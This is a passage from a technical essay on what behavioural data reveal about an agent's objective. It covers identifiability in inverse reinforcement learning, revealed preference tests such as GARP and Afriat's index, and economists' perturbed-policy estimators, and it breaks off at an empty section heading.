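Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the objective, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent or judge chooses. The table combines their results with Skalse and Abate's result on policy rankings, and omits states and transitions that the agent can never reach.

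| What the observer knows | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | The value of every state, and how much worse each other action is |
| Choice probabilities of an agent that follows Luce's rule or has an entropy bonus | Shaping, redistribution |
| A complete ranking of policies | Shaping, redistribution, scale |
| A complete ranking of lotteries over whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, scale |
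| Error-prone comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Error-prone comparisons of parts of runs | Nothing |

The errors in the last two rows follow Luce's rule with a known $\beta$. An observer can therefore infer the size of the differences from how often errors occur, so comparisons with errors identify more than comparisons without them. From error-free comparisons of individual runs, an observer learns only their order. An observer who knows that A beats B and B beats C still can't tell whether B beats a coin flip between A and C, and may therefore fail to find the best policy when the environment is random. Policies often produce such gambles, so a ranking of policies can contain information that a ranking of individual runs lacks.

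### Watching the agent in several environments

Whether shaping cancels out can depend on where each action leads, so shaping that cancels out in one environment may be detectable in another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Differences of scale and constant shifts never affect which policies are optimal in any of their environments, so they call these differences *representational* and set them aside. They call ambiguity *experimental* if it remains because the observer has tried too few environments, and they prove that an observer who can build any environment can reduce this ambiguity as far as desired.

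Their method first finds the agent's favourite state by a knockout tournament. Each environment pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent choose between the two states in each pair. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds of the gamble, each time halving the interval that contains the odds at which the agent is indifferent. For 50 states, this takes six environments for each tournament and seven more to place all the other states to within 1%, or 19 in total. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

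Few observers can freely rebuild a city 19 times, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried produced an error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated square.

For an agent with an entropy bonus, two environments are usually enough. Cao and colleagues prove that they identify the reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ sufficiently, and that a different discount factor can be enough on its own. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run before anyone observes the agent:

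$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_m} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

The matrix $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, $m$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Each environment leaves one free number per state, so the two environments together have $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns. Both environments must imply the same reward, so each action in each state gives one equation. The rank is the number of independent equations, and one unknown, the constant, always remains undetermined. A grid of 100 squares passed the test when the agent's moves went astray 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

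Restricting the reward to states, as in the earlier example with Elm Street, can have a similar effect without a second environment. Shaping usually depends on where an action leads, so it rarely turns one reward on states into another. An exception is a street grid with corners coloured like a chessboard, where a robot that has to move one block at every step alternates between black and white whatever it does. A bonus for black corners then doesn't change any ranking, unless the robot can also wait at a corner.

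Some parts of a reward can't be recovered in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of agents if the state includes something that no action influences, such as the weather. A robot might get a bonus on sunny days, but since it can't make the sun shine, the bonus never affects what it does.

Observation must be longer when the reward depends on what the agent has already done. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, study tasks with stages, such as collecting a parcel, delivering it and returning to the depot. They prove that an observer can recover a task structure that explains the agent's behaviour by knowing how the agent behaves after histories of up to $|\mathcal{S}|u^2$ steps, where $u$ is the largest possible number of stages. For 50 corners and three stages, that is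 450 steps. The observer still can't distinguish this structure from others that produce the same behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly limited goal for agents that respond to each other, which is to find a reward that preserves an agent's best responses. It shows that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

Brown and colleagues, citing Amin and Singh, describe adding noise as an efficient substitute for observing an agent under different dynamics. The two are only partly comparable. If the streets ice over and the robot knows that its wheels slip, it plans a new route, and the distance it keeps from the canal shows how much it wants to avoid falling in. A copy of its old policy with random turns added falls in more often, but the robot has made no new choices. The only new evidence about its values is the claim that the copy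 does worse.

### When the environment changes

A wrong scale is harmless in any environment if the observer only wants to know which policy is best. The scale matters for predicting how often an agent that follows Luce's rule will make mistakes, or for weighing the reward against a second objective. A constant shift is harmless unless the new environment lets the agent end a run early or prolong it.

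Shaping can lead to wrong predictions if the discount factor changes. Suppose the observer has learned the reward with the 8-point potential on Elm Street and uses it to predict a more impatient robot, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Leaving the street still gives a reward of −8, but a delivery one step later is now worth only 5, for a total of −3. Staying there forever gives a total of −1.6, so the observer predicts that the robot will never leave. Under the true reward, the robot would deliver the parcel as fast as before.

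If the discount factor stays the same, the danger depends on whether the observer ties the shaping to the state reached or to the action taken. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, as long as it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. So a bonus of 7.2 for *arriving* on Elm Street, with matching penalties for staying and leaving, does no harm. But if driving straight on from the depot has always led to Elm Street, a bonus of 7.2 for *driving straight on* fits the old data equally well. If the city then blocks the street with a barrier, a robot with this reward would do best to keep driving at the barrier forever, for a return of 72.

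Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If a reward can depend on the next state, none of the standard models of behaviour guarantees that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has the right optimal policies under another, however small the change. Rewards that fit the same behaviour can be 1 apart in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. In this result, transitions that never happened in the old environment can have any reward. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. avoid that part of the problem by making the reward depend only on the state and action.

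The observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without resolving the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that if observing the agent in a third environment would not rule out any more candidate rewards, then every reward that fits its behaviour in the first two gives an optimal policy in the third. They tested this in a grid of 400 states where wind pushes the agent. Because the agent can't influence the wind, the reward remained unidentified however many agents they observed. But after they had observed four agents, each under a different wind pattern, all the remaining candidates led to optimal behaviour under new patterns.

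## How does this compare with revealed preference theory in economics?

In the 1930s, economists began inferring people's preferences from their purchases, and they met many of the same limits. Paul Samuelson started this work because the existing theory was close to circular. He recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), that economists used to insist that people maximise their satisfaction. When asked what satisfaction was, they could only answer that people wouldn't behave as they do unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson wanted to know which purchases would prove the theory wrong.

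Samuelson inferred a shopper's preferences from what they bought and what else they could afford. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more *reveals a preference* for the basket they bought. Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, from 1938, rules out revealing the opposite preference on another occasion. But a shopper's choices can also form a longer cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out these longer cycles would complete the theory, but he couldn't prove it and left it out of his paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and his *strong axiom* rules out cycles of any length.

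Both men assumed the researcher knows what a person would buy at any prices, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Real data contain only a finite number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found the right condition for such data, which economists now call the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. It rules out a cycle only if at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket the shopper bought instead, so a shopper can be indifferent between baskets.

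### Two shopping trips

A shopper spends £10 on Monday and £10 on Tuesday. On Monday an apple costs £1 and a loaf of bread £2, and on Tuesday the prices are the other way round.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 3 loaves | £10 | £11 |
| 2 apples, 4 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| 5 apples | £5 | £10 |

Suppose the shopper buys 4 apples and 3 loaves on Monday, and 5 apples on Tuesday. The 5 apples would have cost only £5 on Monday, so Monday's purchase reveals a preference for the mixed basket. The mixed basket was too expensive on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase doesn't contradict this, and the two purchases satisfy GARP.

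Now suppose the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves on Monday instead. The 5 apples were still affordable that day, but this time Monday's basket was also affordable on Tuesday, for £8. The shopper has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them all, where more of every good always means more utility. To test this, we look for a utility $u_t$ for each purchase and a positive number $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

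$$u_s \leq u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the basket and $p_t$ the list of prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret $\lambda_t$ as the extra utility that one more pound would bring. For the purchases that satisfy GARP, the inequalities are

$$u_{\text{Tue}} \leq u_{\text{Mon}} - 5\lambda_{\text{Mon}}, \qquad u_{\text{Mon}} \leq u_{\text{Tue}} + \lambda_{\text{Tue}}$$

Utilities of 5 for Monday and 0 for Tuesday satisfy these inequalities, with $\lambda_{\text{Mon}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{Tue}} = 5$. Afriat's method turns these numbers into a complete utility function, which for $a$ apples and $b$ loaves is the smaller of $a + 2b - 5$ and $10a + 5b - 50$. No basket affordable on Monday scores above 5, and none affordable on Tuesday scores above 0. For the purchases that violate GARP, the second inequality becomes $u_{\text{Mon}} \leq u_{\text{Tue}} - 2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$.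 Adding it to the first gives $0 \leq -5\lambda_{\text{Mon}} - 2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$ values are positive.

Few people satisfy GARP over many purchases, so economists also measure how badly someone violates it. *Afriat's efficiency index* shrinks every budget to a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and counts a basket as rejected only if it fits the smaller budget. The index is the highest $e$ below which no violations remain. In the example, the 5 apples fit Monday's budget until $e$ drops below 0.5, while Monday's basket fits Tuesday's budget until $e$ drops below 0.8. The cycle breaks as soon as one link does, so the index is 0.8.

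*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the index as a measure of wasted money. If the shopper likes Monday's basket at least as much as Tuesday's, they could have bought it on Tuesday and saved £2. If they prefer Tuesday's basket, they could have bought it on Monday and saved £5. Whatever their tastes, they wasted at least 20% of their budget on one of the two days.

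In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to a language model, GPT-3.5, asking it to divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people's in comparable experiments. Andrews (2026) reviews this work in *Revealed Rationality* and adds that later research found much lower compliance when models played roles such as a biotechnology expert. He also points out that an index of 1 doesn't always mean that the data satisfy GARP. If Monday's basket had cost exactly £10 on Tuesday, the index would have been 1 despite the cycle. A model that passes every test could still have terrible goals, because passing shows only that *some* objective fits its choices.

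### Budgets and altered policies

One purchase shows that the buyer prefers the chosen basket to every other basket within the budget, usually infinitely many. Comparing an agent's policy with one altered version gives a single inequality. But the observer can design the altered version to answer a particular question, while economists outside the laboratory have to use existing market prices.

Those prices may not test the theory at all. Echenique, Lee and Shum, who studied supermarket purchases, note that tests of GARP have little power to detect violations when people's spending varies much more than prices. At the extreme, if prices stay fixed and only the budget changes, the smaller budget set lies inside the larger one, so the shopper can't reveal a preference in both directions.

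Comparisons with altered policies have a similar problem. Every comparison ranks the agent's own policy above an altered one, so the orderings can't form a cycle, whatever the agent is like. The orderings can still contradict each other, because returns are averages. Suppose a robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between a northern and a southern route. Its return is halfway between the returns of always going north and always going south, so it can't be strictly higher than both. In general, for a finite list of altered policies, some reward ranks the agent's policy strictly above them all if and only if the agent's feature counts are not a weighted average of theirs.

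The zero reward problem also arises in economics. Any purchases are consistent with a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Economists exclude this case by assuming that people always want a little more of something. That is plausible for groceries, but an observer can't assume that a robot wants more time on Elm Street, so the observer needs strict orderings or known margins instead.

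When prices change, a shopper chooses again, and the new choice is new evidence about their tastes. So changing prices is more like changing the agent's environment, as Amin and Singh did, than like changing its policy.

Neither method fully determines the objective. In the shopping example, the utility of Monday's basket can exceed Tuesday's by any positive amount, if we adjust the $\lambda$s to match. Policy orderings can bound how much one feature is worth relative to another, because the observer assumes that the return is a weighted sum of feature counts. Economists can similarly get tighter results by assuming that people maximise expected utility.

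### Replacing every instance of an action

A shopper may buy the worse product because they misread the label. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) notes that standard choice data reflect both what people want and what they perceive. To separate the two, economists have studied richer data on how often someone takes each action in each state of the world, including states the person can't see clearly. The condition they use compares a person's decision rule with altered versions of it, so it is the closest match in economics to a policy ordering.

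Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, call the condition *no improving action switches*. It requires that a person can't do better by replacing one action with another every time they would have taken it. For every action $a$ that the person takes and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_{s} q(s)\, P(a \mid s)\, \big[u(a,s) - u(b,s)\big] \geq 0$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the person takes $a$ in that state, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the result. In the language of policies, this is $J(\pi) \geq J(\pi_{a \to b})$, where $\pi_{a \to b}$ is the person's own policy with $b$ in place of $a$ throughout.

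For example, a delivery robot can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge is jammed on half of all days, and the robot has a poor camera. It takes the bridge on 80% of clear days and 30% of jammed days. Let $g$ be the advantage of the bridge on a clear day, and $h$ the advantage of the tunnel on a jammed day. Replacing every bridge crossing with the tunnel loses $g$ on 40% of days and gains $h$ on 15%. Replacing every tunnel crossing with the bridge loses $h$ on 35% of days and gains $g$ on 10%. If neither change is an improvement, then

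$$0.40\,g \geq 0.15\,h, \qquad 0.35\,h \geq 0.10\,g$$

so $g$ is between 0.375 and 3.5 times as large as $h$. The robot often makes the wrong choice, but its behaviour still reveals something about the trade-off.

An observer who altered the robot's choice in one state at a time would get a very different answer. Taking the tunnel on every jammed day, and changing nothing else, would be better for any robot that dislikes jams. If the observer assumed that the robot's own policy was at least as good, they would have to conclude that it doesn't mind jams. The same test on clear days would suggest that it doesn't value a clear bridge either, leaving only a reward that makes the robot indifferent. These comparisons are mistaken because the robot's camera can't reliably tell jammed days from clear ones, so it can't follow the altered policies. Replacing *every* bridge crossing requires no information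 that the robot lacks.

The condition can also fail. In an example from the working-paper version by Caplin and Martin (2011), a person chooses between two actions, one of which leads to prize A and the other to prize B. The first action leads to A 80% of the time, but the person picks each action half the time, regardless of where the prizes are. Someone who preferred A could raise their chance of getting it from 50% to 80% by always choosing the first action, and someone who preferred B could do the same with the second, so only indifference between the prizes explains this behaviour.

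Caplin and Martin prove that some utility function satisfies their condition, with at least one strict inequality, exactly when the data are consistent with someone making the best use of limited perception. This person may perceive the world inaccurately but must know how reliable their perceptions are, so the test doesn't cover people with mistaken beliefs about the odds. Participants in the 2011 experiments made many mistakes, but their choices always satisfied the inequalities.

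The working paper also gives a weaker test, which compares a person's rule only with always taking the same action. When there are several actions, this comparison replaces all the other actions at once and so adds up the separate inequalities. A large loss from one replacement can therefore hide a gain from another, as with uniform noise. Economists who study competition between firms also use altered policies. An estimator by Bajari, Benkard and Levin searches for payoffs under which a firm's observed strategy does better than altered ones.

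People can also choose how carefully to look. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, study when apparent mistakes are consistent with weighing the cost of information against its benefits. The person's choices must satisfy both the condition on actions and a second condition on attention. In an example from their 2014 working paper, someone is right two thirds of the time when the correct answer pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, but three quarters of the time when it pays 10 in both. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise the total expected payoff from 17.5 to about 17.9 with the same total cost of attention, so no such cost can explain this behaviour. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the condition on attention is a special case of GARP.

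### Objections to inferring values from choices

An objective can fit a system's behaviour perfectly even if the system has no values. A physicist can describe a falling apple as following the path that minimises a certain quantity, and can check this by comparing the path with slightly altered ones. But as Samuelson said, nobody would conclude that the apple deliberates. He defended such descriptions because they are useful for prediction. For instance, the rule that light takes the quickest path also predicts how it bends in water. An inferred reward can be defended in the same way if it helps predict a robot's route, but a good fit is not enough to show that the robot values anything.

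Amartya Sen objected that the value of an option can depend on what else is available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a dinner guest who, out of politeness, takes nothing when the fruit basket contains one apple, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest violates the weak axiom without being confused. The usual reply is to describe the options in more detail, so that taking the *last* apple and taking one of two are different outcomes. This works, but if we treat every outcome as different whenever the options change, no choices can violate the axioms.

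The available options can also affect what people notice. Caplin and Dean consider a choice between a safe option that pays 23 and a risky one that pays 21 in one state and 25 in another, where identifying the state takes effort. The differences are small, so the effort may not be worthwhile. Adding an option that pays 30 in the first state and 10 in the second makes it worthwhile, and someone who then discovers that they are in the second state will pick the option that pays 25. Adding the new option makes people choose an old one more often without changing how much they value it.

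Sen's objection applies to policy orderings that an agent reveals or states. For example, a robot's willingness to switch off its random-turn mode could depend on which other modes are on the menu. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to orderings that the observer assumes, because nobody chooses from a menu in that case. The observer still has to include the relevant circumstances in the state, because a reward that scores only "has an apple" can't represent the polite guest.

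Sen also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act out of commitment, against their own welfare. The guest who leaves the last apple might have enjoyed it. This is a serious problem for economists who use choices to measure welfare. It matters less for an observer inferring the objective behind an agent's behaviour, since that objective can include politeness. But the observer can't then assume that satisfying the objective is good for the agent.

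Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that choices can't define preferences because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo's suicide doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, because he thinks she is dead. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the standard approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), arguing that economics aims to explain choices and makes no claims about what goes on in people's minds. An observer who wants to know an agent's values can't use this defence and has to make assumptions about the agent's beliefs, as Caplin and Martin do.

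Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Altered policies help a little with this, because an observer can construct behaviour the agent would never try, such as driving into the canal. But the observer still can't use the agent's choices to rank two such policies against each other.

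## Which perturbed policies pin the objective down?

Economists have a statistical method based on comparing a policy with altered versions of it. A firm's prices and sales are often public, but the cost of improving a product or leaving a market usually isn't. In *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007) estimate such costs by assuming that a firm's strategy earns at least as much as any altered version of it, given what its rivals do. The researcher chooses which altered versions to compare, and this choice can determine whether the method works.

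### Estimating costs in two stages

In the first stage, the researcher uses data to estimate the firm's policy, such as how much it invests at each level of product quality. They also estimate how the market responds to what the firms do.

In the second stage, the researcher simulates the estimated policy and many altered ones. Profit is often a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights $\theta$. A policy's return is then $\theta$ times its feature counts, so one simulation per policy is enough to calculate its return for every candidate $\theta$. Let $g_k(\theta)$ be how much more the firm's own policy earns than the $k$th altered policy if the true weights are $\theta$. The estimate is the $\theta$ that minimises

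$$Q(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\min\{g_k(\theta),\, 0\}\big)^2$$

$Q$ is an average over all the comparisons. A comparison in which the firm's own policy does better counts as zero, however large the margin, and one in which it does worse counts as the square of the shortfall. With margins of 5, 0.2 and −0.3, for example, only the last contributes, and $Q$ is 0.09/3 = 0.03. If many values of $\theta$ fit, another version of the method reports the whole set.

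Bajari and colleagues first test this on a manager who decides each period whether to replace a machine. Keeping a machine of age $s$ costs $\mu s$, and replacing it costs $R$. Random shocks make each option a little better or worse each period, so the manager replaces the machine when the shocks favour replacement by more than a cutoff, which is lower for older machines.

The researcher counts how often the manager replaces machines of each age, works out the cutoffs from these frequencies, and shifts them at random to produce 200 altered policies. A policy that replaces machines later saves on replacements but spends more on upkeep, so if the manager's own policy is better, $R$ can't be too high relative to $\mu$. Similarly, comparisons with policies that replace machines earlier show that $R$ can't be too low.

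The true values in the simulation were $\mu = 1$ and $R = 4$. With 400 observations, the estimates averaged 1.00 and 4.02, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.53. With 50 observations, they averaged 0.89 and 3.57 and varied about four times as much. Orderings alone do not determine the scale of these costs. The method recovers it by assuming that the researcher knows how large the random shocks typically are.

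A second test simulated an industry with up to three competing firms. The estimated cost of investment was accurate, but the estimated payment a firm receives for leaving the market averaged about 5.4, below the true value of 6. This bias disappeared when Bajari and colleagues used the firms' true policies instead of estimated ones. Errors in an estimated policy can make it seem to lose a comparison that the true policy wins. $Q$ penalises these false losses, and errors in the other direction don't offset them.

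### Changes that miss part of the objective

Bajari and colleagues suggest adding a small random amount to the firm's action in every state, or changing the policy in a single state. They require only that the comparisons be varied enough to identify the parameters. *Minimum distance estimators for dynamic games* (Srisuma, 2013) shows that some popular perturbations don't meet this requirement, even when comparing the policy with every alternative would identify the parameters exactly.

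One of his examples is a Cournot game, in which two firms decide at the same time how much to produce. If they produce $a_1$ and $a_2$, the price is $x(1 - b(a_1 + a_2))$, where $x$ describes demand and $b$ is how strongly output lowers the price. Each firm's cost per unit is $c\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a private random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In equilibrium, each firm produces

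$$a = \frac{1}{3b} - \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{2xb}$$

With $b = c = 0.2$ and $x = 2$, this is $1.67 - 0.25\,\varepsilon$, so a firm produces more when its costs are low.

Suppose the researcher knows $b$ and tries to find $c$ by comparing the firm's policy with one that produces an extra $\eta$ in every period. The extra units cost $\eta\, c\,\varepsilon$, which averages zero for any $c$. The altered policy therefore earns $0.4\,\eta^2$ less than the firm's own, whether $c$ is 0.2 or 20. This happens because $c$ is the weight on the feature "output times the cost shock", and adding a constant to output doesn't change that feature's average. No number of additive changes can identify $c$, although they do identify $b$.

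Multiplying output by $1 + \eta$ works better, because it adds more units when costs are low. Using the algebra in Srisuma's supplement to the paper, the altered policy's expected gain over the firm's own policy is

$$0.25\,\eta\,(c - 0.2) - 1.136\,\eta^2$$

If $c$ is 0.2, the first term is zero and every change lowers profit. If the researcher tries $c = 0.4$, producing 2% more seems to raise profit by 0.0005. A firm with such variable costs should adjust its output more than this one does, so exaggerating its adjustments looks profitable. The firm's own policy then appears to earn less than the perturbed one, which counts against $c = 0.4$.

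Srisuma simulated the game with both kinds of change. With multiplicative changes, the estimates of $c$ averaged 0.202, and their standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.06 as the data grew. With 1,000 observations and 300 additive changes, the median estimate was about 0.11, which is roughly half the true value and further from it than the median with 100 observations. The additive method still produced an estimate every time because the shocks don't average exactly zero in a finite sample, so a researcher could not have told from a single estimate that the comparisons contained no real information about $c$.

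Like uniform noise in the earlier examples, an additive change fails here because it combines several different changes into one comparison. Producing more only when costs are high would have revealed something about $c$, as would producing more only when costs are low, but doing both at once cancels the information.

For agents that choose between a few discrete actions, the remedy in Srisuma's supplement is to shift their cutoffs. Suppose an agent replaces a machine whenever the shocks favour replacement by more than 1, but a candidate objective implies a cutoff of 0.8. Lowering the agent's cutoff to 0.9 changes its decision only when the shocks favour replacement by between 0.9 and 1. Replacement is better under the candidate objective in all of these cases, so the agent's own policy loses the comparison. Small enough shifts in both directions therefore expose any error in the candidate's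 cutoff. If the parameters are identifiable at all, these comparisons identify them, even with shifts only in the first period. With several ordered actions, the researcher can shift one boundary at a time.

Srisuma considers this remedy impractical for continuous actions, such as how much to produce, and leaves open how to choose comparisons for them. His estimator avoids the choice by predicting how often the agent would take each action under each candidate objective and comparing these predictions with the data. With 1,000 observations from the Cournot game, its estimates of $c$ had a standard deviation of only 0.004.

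### When the objective function is nearly flat

Multiplicative changes are not a general solution either. Granja and Forte (2026), in *Recursivity and the Estimation of Dynamic Games with Continuous Controls*, tested three ways of altering policies in two simulated industries where firms invest in quality and can enter or leave. The first industry closely follows the one that Bajari and colleagues simulated. The second is based on a study of innovation by car makers, and its firms have private shocks to their investment costs.

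The additive version adds a random amount to each policy, while the multiplicative version scales it up or down by 5% or 10%. The third version redraws the estimated policy's coefficients at random, within their statistical uncertainty. Granja and Forte compare all three with a "recursive" method, which works out what a firm should do under each candidate objective and checks that against what the firm did. The table shows average estimates over 500 simulated data sets.

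| Parameter | True value | Recursive | Additive | Multiplicative | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment cost, first industry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.54 | −4.21 |
| Investment cost (linear part), second industry | 2.63 | 2.92 | −4.97 | −5.00 | −4.83 |
| Entry cost, second industry | 11.0 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| Payment for leaving, second industry | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

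In the first industry, the additive estimates of the investment cost had a standard deviation of only 0.03, so they clustered tightly around the wrong value. Bajari and colleagues had recovered this cost accurately with additive changes. The two simulations differ in several ways, including how consumers choose and how product quality declines, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it does show that additive changes can work in one industry and fail in a similar one.

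The failure in the second industry was more extreme. All three versions produced negative estimates of the cost of investing, and many of the estimates were at the edge of the search range. Granja and Forte attribute this to an objective function $Q$ that is almost flat in the investment costs around their true values.

The Cournot game shows how $Q$ can be flat. If the researcher scales output only by 5% or 10%, $c = 0.4$ passes every test, because producing 5% more lowers expected profit under that candidate too. If $b$ is correct, $Q$ is exactly zero for every $c$ between 0 and 0.42. The researcher would have to scale output up by less than 4.4% to detect that 0.4 is wrong. Srisuma drew the scaling factors from a wide bell curve, and only about one in forty falls in that range.

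Even the best scaling, 2.2%, makes the firm's policy lose by only 0.00055, or about 0.05% of its profit. $Q$ squares this shortfall, giving about 0.0000003. Small errors in the simulated returns can easily exceed that. When they do, they determine where $Q$ is lowest, and the minimum can be far from the truth or at the edge of the allowed range.

The researcher can avoid most of this problem by keeping the firm's average output the same and doubling only its response to costs, from $1.67 - 0.25\,\varepsilon$ to $1.67 - 0.5\,\varepsilon$. Under $c = 0.4$, this change seems to raise profit by 0.025, about 45 times as much as the best scaling does. Scaling also changes average output, which lowers profit whatever $c$ is, and this loss hides most of the evidence about $c$.

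### Very small changes

An observer can calculate the effect of an infinitesimal change instead of testing many small ones. Suppose a delivery robot can drive its route at any speed $v$, taking $27/v$ minutes and using $v^2$ units of battery. It chooses a speed of 3, which takes 9 minutes and 9 units of battery. At this speed, driving slightly faster saves time at a rate of 3 minutes per unit of speed and uses extra battery at a rate of 6 units. If the time saved were worth more or less to the robot than the extra battery, it would do better by speeding up or slowing down. Since it stays at 3, a minute must be worth exactly 2 units of battery to it.

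Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, apply this reasoning to policies with many adjustable parameters. The *policy gradient* lists how fast the return changes as each parameter changes. If the agent's policy is optimal and every parameter could move in either direction, the gradient is zero under the agent's true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this means

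$$\sum_i w_i\, \nabla \mu_i = 0$$

where $\nabla\mu_i$ lists how fast the $i$th feature count changes with each parameter. Each parameter contributes one equation, which is much more informative than an inequality. The observer also doesn't have to calculate an optimal policy for every candidate reward, as many IRL methods do.

One equation is enough to determine the robot's two weights, apart from their scale. If the robot also cared about noise, we couldn't determine all three weights from its speed alone. Pirotta and Restelli point out that the solution may not be unique when the reward has more features than the policy has parameters, because the policy can then influence only some of what the reward measures.

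The equations also require that the agent could have changed its policy in either direction. If 3 is the robot's top speed, we learn only that a minute is worth *at least* 2 units of battery. A policy that always takes the same action causes a similar problem. Researchers often model choices between discrete actions with a formula like Luce's rule. As one action's probability approaches 1 under such a formula, the gradient approaches zero for every reward. The observer would then mistake the lack of randomness for evidence that every reward fits.

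Errors in the estimated gradients matter more when the features respond to changes in similar ways. Pirotta and Restelli prove that the distance between the true and estimated weights is at most

$$\sqrt{2\Big(1 - \sqrt{1 - (\bar\varepsilon/\bar\rho)^2}\Big)}$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any feature's gradient. If we plot each feature's gradient as a point, $\bar\rho$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape they span. When $\bar\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\bar\rho$, the weights are off by at most about 0.1. When the two are equal, the limit is 1.41, which is the greatest possible distance between any two sets of weights that the method allows. Gradients that point in nearly the same direction make $\bar\rho$ small, so even precise estimates can leave the weights very uncertain.

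A policy with a zero gradient could be the agent's worst policy rather than its best. For example, a robot that wants to waste time and battery, and values a wasted minute as much as 2 wasted units of battery, also has a zero gradient at speed 3, but it would prefer any other speed. Pirotta and Restelli exclude this case by requiring that no weight be negative, which works if the observer knows which features the agent likes.

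Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the second derivative of the return, which shows whether the return curves downwards or upwards around the policy. They first find the rewards that make the gradient zero, then choose the one that penalises departures from the agent's policy most heavily. This is similar to Ng and Russell's suggestion of separating the agent's policy from worse ones as widely as possible. But if an agent is nearly indifferent to small departures, the method overstates how much the agent cares about them. Metelli (2017), in a master's thesis of the same title, reports that new agents learned faster from the inferred reward than from the true one. Faster learning is useful for training, but it doesn't show that the inferred reward is the original agent's.

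Very small changes also can't rule out that a very different policy would be better. If a robot passes a building on the left, shifting its path by a few centimetres may make the path worse, even though passing on the right would be better. The earlier result that single changes are enough doesn't help here, because it requires testing every action in every state, not just small changes to the agent's path. Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun (2012) developed an IRL method for demonstrations that are only *locally* optimal in this sense. It doesn't treat the robot's path as evidence that the left side is better than the right. Pirotta and Restelli note that Levine and Koltun's method, unlike their own, requires the observer to know how the environment works.

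Agents that are still learning can provide the comparisons themselves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) observe a sequence of policies from an agent that they assume improves by following its gradient. For example, if a robot speeds up from 2 to 2.1, the observer can infer that more speed raises its return there. An observer who knows how large a step the robot takes for a given gradient can also infer the size of the gradient from the size of the change. The agent doesn't need to have reached an optimum, but the observer does need to know how it learns.

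### Choosing the direction and size of a change

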